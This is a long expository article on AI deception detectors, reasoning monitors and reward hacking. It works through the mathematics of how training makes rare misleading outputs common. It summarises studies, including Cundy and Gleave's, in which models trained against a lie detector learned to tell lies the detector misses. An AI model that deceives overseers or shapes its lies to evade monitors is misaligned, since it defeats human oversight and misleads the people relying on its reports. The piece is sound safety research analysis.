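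Outside assessors may help, as long as the developer can't keep adjusting a model to their tests. OpenAI has published much of its monitorability evaluation for others to use, though some tests rely on private or restricted data. It has also given several independent groups access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Apollo will have access to training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. This access could reveal failed versions that a test of the released model would miss.

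### Whether the withheld detector works

All of this assumes that the detector was good to begin with. To test it, the utility needs some answers it knows are lies and others it knows are honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody yet has enough suitable examples. Developers worry most about cases where a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and it is hard to establish that a model has done this.

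A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit. Researchers can run similar tests on language models by changing what the model knows about its listener, but the answer is often unclear. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. A detector that recognises this habit may fail on a model that is trying to make its listener believe something, because the two models may have little in common internally.

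The researchers consider several ways around the problem and expect each to help a little. Developers could look for statements that the model believes to be false and ignore its intentions, but they would still have to know what it believes. They could train models to lie, but they would also have to know what those models believe. The researchers think labels based on a model's chain of thought are sound for current models but may not remain so. The different monitors therefore depend on each other, because if training gradually makes reasoning less informative, developers will also lose their best way of checking detectors that read activations.

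In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build better examples. They count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. For their first set, they took 31 openly available models with between 2 billion and about 1 trillion parameters and found trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then gave each model instructions that led it to answer either honestly or falsely. All four detectors they tested did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

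For a harder set, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One had learned to treat the user as a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine endings, but when asked directly, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only the examples in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected answers to unfamiliar questions, and the two base models used for these gender experiments showed the expected behaviour in 60 and 78 percent of such cases.

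Three of the detectors do not read the reasoning. The Apollo probe reads activations while the model answers, and the Did-You-Lie probe reads them as the model replies yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector measures the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" in response to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives their median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing would score 0.50.

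| Detector | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the utility's detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, with equal error rates on misleading and honest models, a pass would reduce the chance that a model misleads from 20 percent to only about 12 percent.

Training explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the same gender secret in untrained models, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, so they seem to fail on this type of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training weakened it. The Apollo probe's threshold for calling an answer a lie may also be part of its problem. Its scores ranked a random lie above a random honest answer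 about 75 percent of the time, which is far better than its verdicts. Such thresholds are easy to get wrong. An earlier paper reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of ordinary answers, but when Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2 percent.

A language model that read the reasoning did best at detecting trained lying, scoring 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, so they expected this detector to do well. They think this circularity is hard to avoid. Researchers have to detect a lie somehow to prove that a model believes the opposite of what it tells people, so every test set consists of lies that somebody could detect. Cooney and colleagues did not train any model against the detectors, but think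 doing so is an important next step.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The more ambitious hope is that a detector would let a developer claim with, say, 95 percent confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider this far out of reach. The more modest hope is that a detector can be one tool among several, which only requires it to give some useful signal. A withheld detector can already do this, for example by helping the utility decide which reports an auditor should read first. But passing the detector isn't yet enough to justify releasing a model.

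### The cost of not training on a good detector

Critics of the rule think it wastes information. A detector used throughout training could give the utility thousands of corrections, each for a particular report. If the engineers may only look at the results, they have to guess what caused the problem and change the training data, which is slower and may not work. Meanwhile, the manager keeps receiving misleading reports that the detector could have helped prevent.

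Training towards honesty does seem to reduce measured deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research in which two models learned to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. Covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other. This training taught the rules and didn't use a lie detector as the reward, so the result only indirectly supports the critics. OpenAI also warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests. A detector kept out of training would have helped show how much of the improvement was real.

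Anwar and colleagues provide a stronger argument against a blanket rule. In one set of runs, they kept the reward for satisfying the monitor but added another for reasoning that was informative about the answer. The added reward for an answer o with reasoning z is based on

log π(o | z, x) − log [average of π(o | z′, x)],

where π is the model's own probability and the average covers the reasoning z′ from 16 attempts at the same prompt x, including z itself. It is high when an answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from a typical attempt. With this addition, the monitor stayed accurate in all three tasks. The model gave up the loophole in programming, never took to it in mathematics, and used it less in Lean.

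Researchers also tried rewarding the model whenever the monitor reached the correct verdict. This requires knowing the truth during training, which the utility usually doesn't. The rule treats this reward the same as one for a clean verdict, but a model rewarded for clean verdicts benefits from every mistake the monitor makes in its favour, so that training destroys evidence. Rewarding correct verdicts makes those mistakes count against the model, and may add to the evidence.

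A model could also exploit the informative-reasoning reward. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and telling it in some runs how the reward worked. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the reward in about 1 percent of answers. That rate is reassuring for now, but the training lasted 500 steps, and 1 percent is a hundred times the rate at which the utility's model left out the backup pump.

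For lie detection, Cooney and colleagues similarly suggest using reinforcement learning to train a model to confess when asked whether it lied. Whether this is better than withholding the detector depends on how good the detector is. At a balanced accuracy near 0.50 on trained lying, the detector provides almost no evidence to protect and almost no signal to train on. As the detector improves, the utility could gain more from training on it, but would also lose more if the training ruined it.

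## How much selection makes a rare case common

The utility's risk from training on its tests depends on how quickly training would make accidental passes common. Before training, 2,000 of every 10,000 reports pass the tests and inform the manager, and 1 passes and misleads her. Whether misleading passes stay rare depends mostly on how much extra reward they earn, how strong the training pressure is, and how rare they were to begin with. The calculations about the utility are illustrations that apply standard formulas to invented figures, and they come from no published source.

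### Filtering leaves the ratio alone

Suppose the utility discards every report that fails. The filter keeps 2,001 of every 10,000, and the ratio of misleading reports to good ones is still 1 to 2,000. The ratio would be the same if the filter removed only half of the failures, or if the utility ran it a hundred times. The filter moves the output 1.6 nats from the base policy, since ln(1/0.2001) ≈ 1.6, but it doesn't make misleading reports more common relative to good ones. So a rare loophole doesn't guarantee that a specification will fail.

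Training on a pass-or-fail reward isn't quite the same as filtering, though. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) points out that every policy that always passes earns the same reward. A model that keeps the base policy's variety scores no better than one that repeats a single passing report, so the reward alone doesn't determine the proportions of different passing reports. Adding a KL penalty does determine them. As the penalty gets weaker, the best possible policy approaches the "filtered model", which is the base policy with the failures removed and the passing reports in their original proportions.

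An actual network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and Dymetman argues that a weak penalty then favours a policy that concentrates on a few passing outputs. His toy example has five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy is valid 93 percent of the time and nearly keeps the base proportions, while another is valid 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on one output. If the penalty is weak enough, training favours the second policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces such collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts.

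If the utility's training collapsed onto one kind of passing report, chosen in proportion to the base policy's shares, there would be a 1 in 2,001 chance that it settled on the misleading kind. The manager would then be misled every week instead of once in 38 years, though the expected rate of misleading reports would be the same as without the collapse.

### A small extra reward

Now suppose again that, because of managers' ratings, a report that leaves out an expensive repair earns slightly more than a candid one. Call the difference Δ. The developer maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure. If π₀ is the base policy and r(x) is the reward for report x, the best policy π is

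π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β).

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It holds because, at the best policy, moving a little probability from one report to another can't increase the reward minus the penalty. Such a move changes the reward by the difference in r and the penalty by β times the difference in ln(π/π₀). These two changes must be equal, so r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) has the same value for every report, and solving for π gives the formula.

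When we divide the formula for misleading reports by the formula for good ones, whatever they earn in common drops out:

misleading : good = (1/2,000) × exp(Δ/β).

They become equally common when exp(Δ/β) = 2,000, or Δ/β = ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6. The table shows the stages before that point, assuming the manager receives one passing report a week.

| Δ/β | Share of passing reports that mislead | One misleading report about every |
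|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 38 years |
| 3 | 1% | 2 years |
| 5 | 7% | 14 weeks |
| 7.6 | 50% | 2 weeks |
| 10 | 92% | week |

If leaving out a repair earns an extra 0.1, a β of 0.1 gives Δ/β = 1, and the manager would hardly notice the change. A β of 0.01 gives Δ/β = 10, and nearly every report misleads her. The sign of Δ matters even more than its size. If managers preferred candour, Δ would be negative and the same pressure would make accidents rarer. At Δ/β = −2.3, there would be one misleading report for every 20,000 good ones. Sceptics and proponents of the general argument therefore disagree mostly about Δ, and neither side can settle that by pointing out that the tests are imperfect.

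The formula describes where training ends if it finds the best policy. To see how training gets there, suppose each update multiplies the ratio by 1.05. The ratio then reaches parity after about 156 updates, because ln 2,000 / ln 1.05 ≈ 156. The share of passing reports that mislead is about 2 percent after 78 updates and 98 percent after 234. An engineer who audited 100 passing reports at update 50 would have a better than even chance of finding no misleading ones, although they would already be 11 times as common as at the start.

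A KL penalty eventually stops this growth. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a policy that chooses among good and bad answers, and finds that the penalty pulls the log of their ratio back towards its original value, more strongly the further it has moved. If the reward raises this log ratio at a steady rate Δ and the penalty lowers it at β times the distance it has moved, the two balance when it has risen by Δ/β. Exponential tilting gives the same result. Without a penalty, the ratio keeps rising as long as training continues.

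### The best of many drafts

The utility could also leave the model unchanged, have it draft n reports each week, and send the one with the highest score. Suppose a misleading report that passes always scores higher than every candid one. The manager is then misled whenever the drafts include such a report, which has probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This probability is about 1 percent with 100 drafts, about 10 percent with 1,000, and 50 percent with about 6,900.

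Researchers usually express this kind of selection as a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats,

as do Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. To derive it, give each possible report a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's reports that score below it. A single draft is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which works out to the formula if no two reports tie. The best of 2 drafts is 0.2 nats from the base policy, the best of 100 is 3.6, and the best of 6,900 is 7.8.

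A developer can't convert that last figure into a safe limit for training. A policy whose reports all pass, with half of them misleading, is only 4.7 nats from the utility's base policy. By the formula, picking the best of 300 drafts moves about as far from the base policy, but it would mislead the manager only 3 percent of the time. Most of its divergence comes from selecting among good reports, whereas training can reach the same divergence by favoring the one kind of report that gets a higher reward.

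### What extra rarity buys

If the misleading report started out ten times rarer, parity would require a Δ/β of 9.9 instead of 7.6, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. With growth of 5 percent per update, that delays parity by about 47 updates. The best-of-n method would need ten times as many drafts, or about 69,000. Rarity therefore protects well against best-of-n selection but much less well against training, because each update builds on the increase from the previous one.

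Stronger training pressure can easily make up for greater rarity. Halving β doubles Δ/β, which squares exp(Δ/β). If the original β brought a 1-in-2,000 case to parity, the halved β does the same for a 1-in-4-million case.

These figures depend on assumptions that may be wrong, so they could be too high or too low. A new test that passes every good report and catches nine in ten misleading ones adds 2.3 to the required Δ/β. Three such tests add 6.9 if their errors are independent, but only 2.3 if they all miss the same reports.

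The policy must also write the misleading report during training, or there will be nothing to reinforce. If the base policy wrote it only once in 100 million attempts, a run of a million reports would have a 99 percent chance of never including it. Exponential tilting doesn't account for this because it describes the best possible policy, whether or not training can find it.

The update count also assumes that learning doesn't make good reports more common. If each update raised the frequency of good reports by 3 percent and that of misleading ones by 5 percent, the two would become equally common after about 395 updates instead of 156. A developer who stopped at 200 would have gained far more good reports than misleading ones.

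The direction of the KL penalty matters too. Developers normally average the log ratio over the trained model's reports. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* examines a penalty that averages over the base policy's outputs, known as forward KL. If a strategy has base probability ν and earns at least Δ more than every alternative, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that it takes over at least 1 − ε of the probability once

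Δ/β ≥ (1 − ν)/ε.

For a share of one half, the right-hand side is at most 2, whether the strategy began at 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million. A forward penalty increases when a model stops writing what the base policy used to write, but hardly at all when the model starts writing something the base policy almost never wrote.

### Gans's rare hack

The economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small numerical example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true acceptability and a "spurious" score for something that evaluators reward by mistake. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

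| Answer | Base probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The average acceptability under the base policy is 0.743. The third answer is the least acceptable, but it gets slightly more reward than the most acceptable one. As the weight on the KL penalty falls towards zero, the model comes to give only the third answer, and average acceptability drops to 0.4. Gans concludes that the trained model must be worse than the base policy when the weight is below some threshold.

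Before that point, average acceptability in his example rises and then falls as the weight decreases. At a weight of 0.1, exponential tilting raises it to 0.82, because training mostly replaces the second answer with the first. It peaks at about 0.86 when the weight is near 0.035. Then the third answer begins to displace the first, and acceptability is back at its starting level when the weight is about 0.0083. At 0.005 it is 0.55.

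A developer would have had little warning of this from the base policy's answers, where reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88. The damage comes from an error that gives an advantage of only 0.02 to an answer the model gives 2 percent of the time. However, the developer would have to weaken the penalty by a factor of more than four after the peak before the model became worse than the one they started with. They could stop in time if they measured acceptability along the way, but not by watching only the reward, which rises throughout.

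### When a KL penalty is enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) addresses the more general question of how large the errors in a reward can get. It models the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The effect of a KL penalty depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light otherwise. The normal distribution has light tails, while power laws, which describe things like city sizes, have heavy ones.

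Their first theorem is that, if a reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. It does this by making an extreme outcome slightly less rare. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their frequency to once in a thousand adds more than 1 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to once in a million adds just as much reward, with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. With normally distributed errors, the divergence grows as the errors get more extreme. Adding about 1 to the average by producing errors above 10 standard deviations once in ten outputs requires a divergence of about 5 nats.

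Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value has a light tail, it can stay at about the base policy's level while the reward grows without limit. They call this outcome "catastrophic", though it means only that the model ends up no better than before. They prove only that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics.

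They prove that when the error is light-tailed, the true value of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens. But the theorem requires that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has no upper bound, and they concede that independence probably fails in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the error is light-tailed but depends on the true value V, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of V, but it can be large when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and the average true value levels off at no more than 1.

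Gans's example fails for a similar reason. His rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so they can't have heavy tails, but the worst answer gets the highest reward. The utility's tests are also bounded, because a report either passes or fails. The bound prevents one rare report from getting an enormous score, but it doesn't protect against a common type of omission with a small advantage.

To see which kind of tail real rewards have, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. For that string to become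 about as likely as everything else the model writes combined, Δ/β would have to be well over 1,000. Unlike that single string of gibberish, the utility's accident is a whole class of fluent reports, which the model already writes once in 10,000 attempts.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study tails without a KL penalty. They keep only the cases with the highest scores and ask whether, among those, a higher score still goes with a better result. In most of their theorems the error is independent of the goal. They speak of a weak Goodhart's law when further selection becomes useless and a strong one when it becomes harmful:

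- If the goal is bounded and the errors are exponential, the goal rises and then levels off.
- If both are normal, the correlation among the selected cases goes to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, the correlation turns negative, and selecting harder undoes some of the earlier gain.

Suppose a measure's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99. If its errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against keeping fewer than the top 14 percent of cases, which is roughly like choosing the best of seven drafts. Their rule of thumb would allow selecting about one case in 50 billion with normally distributed errors. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent under power-law errors would require a correlation of 0.99995.

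But as long as errors are independent of the goal, selecting for a high score can't bring the average result below its starting level. Even under the strong law, selection only undoes the gains from earlier selection. The model can become worse than the base policy only if high scores coincide with low value, as they do in Gans's example or when ignored features compete for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct such a case by letting the size of the error's tail depend on the goal, so that the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Selection then drives the goal down without limit, even though the error averages zero everywhere.

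### A penalty that charges more for rare reports

KL divergence is a poor way to detect that rare accidents are becoming common. If the utility's model went from misleading the manager in 1 report out of 10,000 to 1 out of 100, and everything else kept its old proportions, its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.04 nats.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a different penalty, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It averages the square of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over the base policy's outputs. Squaring the ratio makes the penalty very large when the trained policy often writes something the base policy hardly ever wrote. For the utility, the two measures compare as follows.

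| Change from the base policy | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Passing but misleading reports rise to 1% | 0.04 | 1 |
| All reports pass, in the old proportions | 1.6 | 4 |
| All reports pass, and half of them mislead | 4.7 | 2,500 |

The disastrous policy in the last row is about three times as far from the base policy as harmless filtering when measured by KL divergence, but more than 600 times as far when measured by χ² divergence. Under a χ² penalty, the best policy raises a report's probability in proportion to its extra reward rather than exponentially, so a report that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times the advantage to reach parity.

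The theory starts from a definition. A proxy reward is a reasonable one if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy had. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. For a single choice like Gans's, a bound of this kind follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If c is the correlation, and one measures each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, then

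true gain ≥ c × proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²).

In Gans's example, a policy that always gives the first answer has a χ² of about 1, and the bound guarantees that acceptability rises by at least 0.057. It actually rises by 0.157. A policy that always gives the third answer has a χ² of 49, and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.35. The actual loss is 0.343. A developer who knew only the correlation and the divergence could therefore have approved the good policy and refused the bad one. The developer would still need some measurements of true value to estimate the correlation, but only on the base policy's outputs.

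Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action. The standard penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions, but a small change in those can lead a system into very different situations. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language model training, the new penalty led to better true reward than the standard one.

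The drawback is that the penalty restricts rare improvements as much as equally rare loopholes. If the base policy wrote an exceptionally clear report once in 10,000 attempts, a χ² penalty would limit how common such reports could become. The penalty suits a developer whose base policy is already decent and who mainly wants to avoid making it worse.

### How much a limited measure can teach

Two results from 2026 link the amount of safe optimization to the amount of information in the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the observation that ignorance is fairly harmless in an incompetent system. A robot run by an untrained network falls over. A supremely capable robot that maximized an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They ask how many bits about people's true preferences a reward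 must contain for such a capable system to stay above a safety threshold v. Their answer is

bits ≥ (1/a) × D(v ‖ w).

Here a is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, w is roughly the value it would reach by maximizing an arbitrary reward, and D is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities v and w. If v is 0.5 and w is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the reward then needs 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could supply in an afternoon. If a is one in a trillion, it needs 500 gigabytes. So the conclusion that safe rewards are out of reach depends heavily on how small a is. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be tiny in complex environments, because an outcome in their model is an entire future history.

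The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the system knows its environment, fully maximizes a fixed reward, and receives reward only for outcomes. It also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent of one another and of which outcomes the system can bring about. The values are not independent of one another in the utility's case, because an engineer who learns that omitting a pump is bad has learned something about omitting a valve. A second version of the theorem lets outcomes form groups that share a value, but its bound is weaker when whole groups are easier to reach than single outcomes.

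Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information the developer can supply, there is a reward with that much information that improves on the starting point when optimized with some limited amount of pressure. This requires only that some of the equally good starting policies turn out better than others in the real environment. As with Gans's threshold, the theorem shows that a good setting exists but not how to find it.

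Experiments on finding that setting began with Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, and optimized against the proxies. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the large model's score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline occurred because the proxy's errors depended on the true value, since light-tailed errors independent of that value shouldn't produce one.

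Aouad and colleagues add the amount of training data to this picture. Let M be the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from, K the KL budget in nats, p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the standard deviation of the true reward. Then the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4. The limit on the gain is then about 3.6 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 6.4 nats can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful budget by only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, the same amount that applies to a tenfold change in rarity. The proof assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, that whoever picks the comparisons has no advance information about those rewards, and that the base policy reflects none. It doesn't predict the decline that Gao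 and colleagues observed.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best achievable score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The trend also held when they flipped about a third of the labels to simulate human disagreement.

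However, they used a fixed model rather than training policies against the proxies. The model wrote a pool of 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, and they then picked the best responses or reweighted them. An accident that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear in a little over half of the pools, and one that occurs once in a million would appear in about one of the 128. Reinforcement learning could still find the rarer accident over a long run and make it more frequent, but an experiment of this size would probably contain too few examples for anyone to notice.

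## What models did when trained against lie detectors and reasoning monitors

A detector's errors may do no harm if the model never encounters them in training or gains no extra reward by exploiting them. Researchers have tested this by rewarding language models for misleading people, using a detector to discourage it, and counting how often the trained models lied. The loopholes in these experiments are far more common than the utility's one report in 10,000, because most of the detectors miss between 1 and 45 percent of lies from the start. The results are therefore good evidence about what models learn to do when a loophole is easy to find, but weak evidence about whether they would find a rare one.

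### Paying for undetected lies

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, while the deceptive one denies that anything happened and mentions that usage is up 12 percent. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it, so they don't have to decide what the model intended.

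Cundy and Gleave imagine a developer who can hire cheap or expensive labelers to compare answers. The cheap ones usually prefer a lie to a truthful answer, while the expensive ones recognise the lie and usually reject it. To save money, the developer trains a lie detector on 5 percent of the examples and sends an answer to the expensive labelers only if the detector flags it. The detector reads the activations in the model's middle layer. Cundy and Gleave could adjust its threshold to choose how many lies it caught and how many truthful answers it wrongly flagged.

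A program, rather than people, labeled the answers in the experiment. It assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie, and a standard formula turned the difference between two values into the probability of preferring one answer to the other. By this formula, an undetected lie is preferred to the truth about 73 percent of the time, and a detected lie about 12 percent of the time (the paper gives 5 percent for the detected lie).

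### What lying earns

Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies, and a model lies without regard to which lies it catches. The model then earns −1 with probability t and 2 with probability 1 − t, so its average reward is

−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns 1, so indiscriminate lying earns more only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. It earns 0.29 on average if the detector catches 57 percent of lies, and −0.85 if it catches 95 percent. Judged by these averages, even a mediocre detector should make honesty the better policy.

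But a model that tells only lies the detector misses earns 2 for each one, however few such lies there are. If only a share e of its lies go undetected, it earns 3e − 1 on average, which is more than it earns by telling the truth if e is above two thirds. With a detector that catches 57 percent of lies, 43 percent already go undetected by accident, so training has to raise that share by about half. With a detector that catches 95 percent, training has to raise it from 5 percent to 67 percent.

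A model that lies indiscriminately will sometimes satisfy a lie detector by accident, because every detector makes mistakes. If training has favoured the lies that pass, the satisfaction is sought, and many more lies will pass than we would expect from the detector's error rate, even if the model doesn't know that a detector exists.

The average rewards also show why a developer would want such a detector. Suppose one in ten of 120,000 answers is a lie. Cundy and Gleave calculate that a developer using a detector trained on only 300 examples would buy about 18,000 expensive labels, including those used for training. If the detector catches 80 percent of lies, the average reward for indiscriminate lying is −0.4. If the developer spent the same 18,000 labels on random checks, it would be roughly 1.5, more than the reward for telling the truth. The detector therefore makes better use of the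 labels, as long as the model doesn't adapt to it.

### Exploration

Cundy and Gleave trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each labeled pair more likely relative to the other. The model doesn't write any answers during DPO training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each question. A reward model trained to predict the labels scores them, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. This lets GRPO explore, reinforcing answers that were never in the dataset.

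In both methods, the detector affects training only through the labels. GPT-4o, another language model, judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive and agreed with human judges 91 percent of the time.

With GRPO, more than 85 percent of answers were deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies. In an evaluation on 100 questions, a model trained with a detector that caught 57 percent of lies gave 93 deceptive answers, while one trained with a detector that caught 95 percent gave 8. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. A DPO model trained with a detector that caught 82 percent of lies gave 15 deceptive answers out of 100.

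The labels alone don't explain the 93 lies. With a 57 percent detector, the lie is labelled as the better answer in about 38 percent of pairs, so a model that matched that proportion would lie in about 38 of 100 answers. With the 82 percent detector, the lie is labelled as better in about 23 percent of pairs, and the DPO model lied less often than that.

The detector's scores are more direct evidence of selection. If the 93 lies had been ordinary ones, a detector that catches 57 percent of lies should have flagged about 53 of them, but almost all of the model's answers scored below the threshold used in training. Training had apparently selected for the kinds of lies that the detector missed, and they became the model's normal way of answering. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the DPO model may have been largely unable to tailor its answers to the detector, and had learned mainly that labelers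 sometimes prefer lies.

Even after the model had learned to get past the detector, many of the 93 lies scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms. A developer who relied on the original threshold would have thought the model almost never lied.

### The detection rate and the KL penalty

GRPO produced a mostly honest model when the detector caught 95 percent of lies, even though undetected lies still earned 2. The reason seems to be that the reward model has to learn from the labels which lies earn 2, and a better detector leaves it fewer examples. Cundy and Gleave checked this with a stronger reward model that learned from the assigned values themselves instead of the noisy preferences. It recognised about 70 percent of the undetected lies when the original detector caught about 60 percent of lies, but only about 35 percent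 when the detection rate was 88 percent.

Training with the stronger reward model generally led to more deception at a given detection rate. A good detector can therefore protect honesty by making the loophole hard to learn, even though exploiting it would still earn reward. This protection could weaken as reward models learn more from fewer examples.

The change in behaviour was also abrupt. As the detection rate fell from 88 to 70 percent, the stronger reward model's recognition of undetected lies improved only from 35 to 55 percent, but the trained model's deception rate jumped from about 25 to about 90 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this improvement explains the whole jump. Exponential tilting would predict an abrupt change, since a modest increase in a lie's advantage can greatly increase how often the model tells it, but they did not test this explanation.

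The KL penalty, which limits how far training can shift a model towards answers that were rare at the start, also made a large difference. Cundy and Gleave measured the shift from a reference model, a copy of the original that had first been trained to imitate the preferred answers and did not lie often. With a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, models with a weak penalty (a weight below 0.05) gave undetected deceptive answers about 90 percent of the time. As the weight increased, deception fell towards zero. With a 91 percent detector, the weight mattered much less, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

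A rough calculation suggests that the penalty was not the only thing keeping the models honest. With Cundy and Gleave's usual penalty weight (β) of 0.1 and a reward advantage (Δ) of 1 for an undetected lie, Δ/β is 10. Under the tilting formula, such lies would become as common as the truth even if they started about 22,000 times rarer. Models trained with good detectors stayed mostly honest at this weight, which makes sense if their reward models gave undetected lies an advantage well below 1.

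### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave could not say whether larger models would make the problem better or worse. Lie detectors tend to work better on larger models, but a larger reward model should also be better at learning which lies go undetected. Their comparison of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

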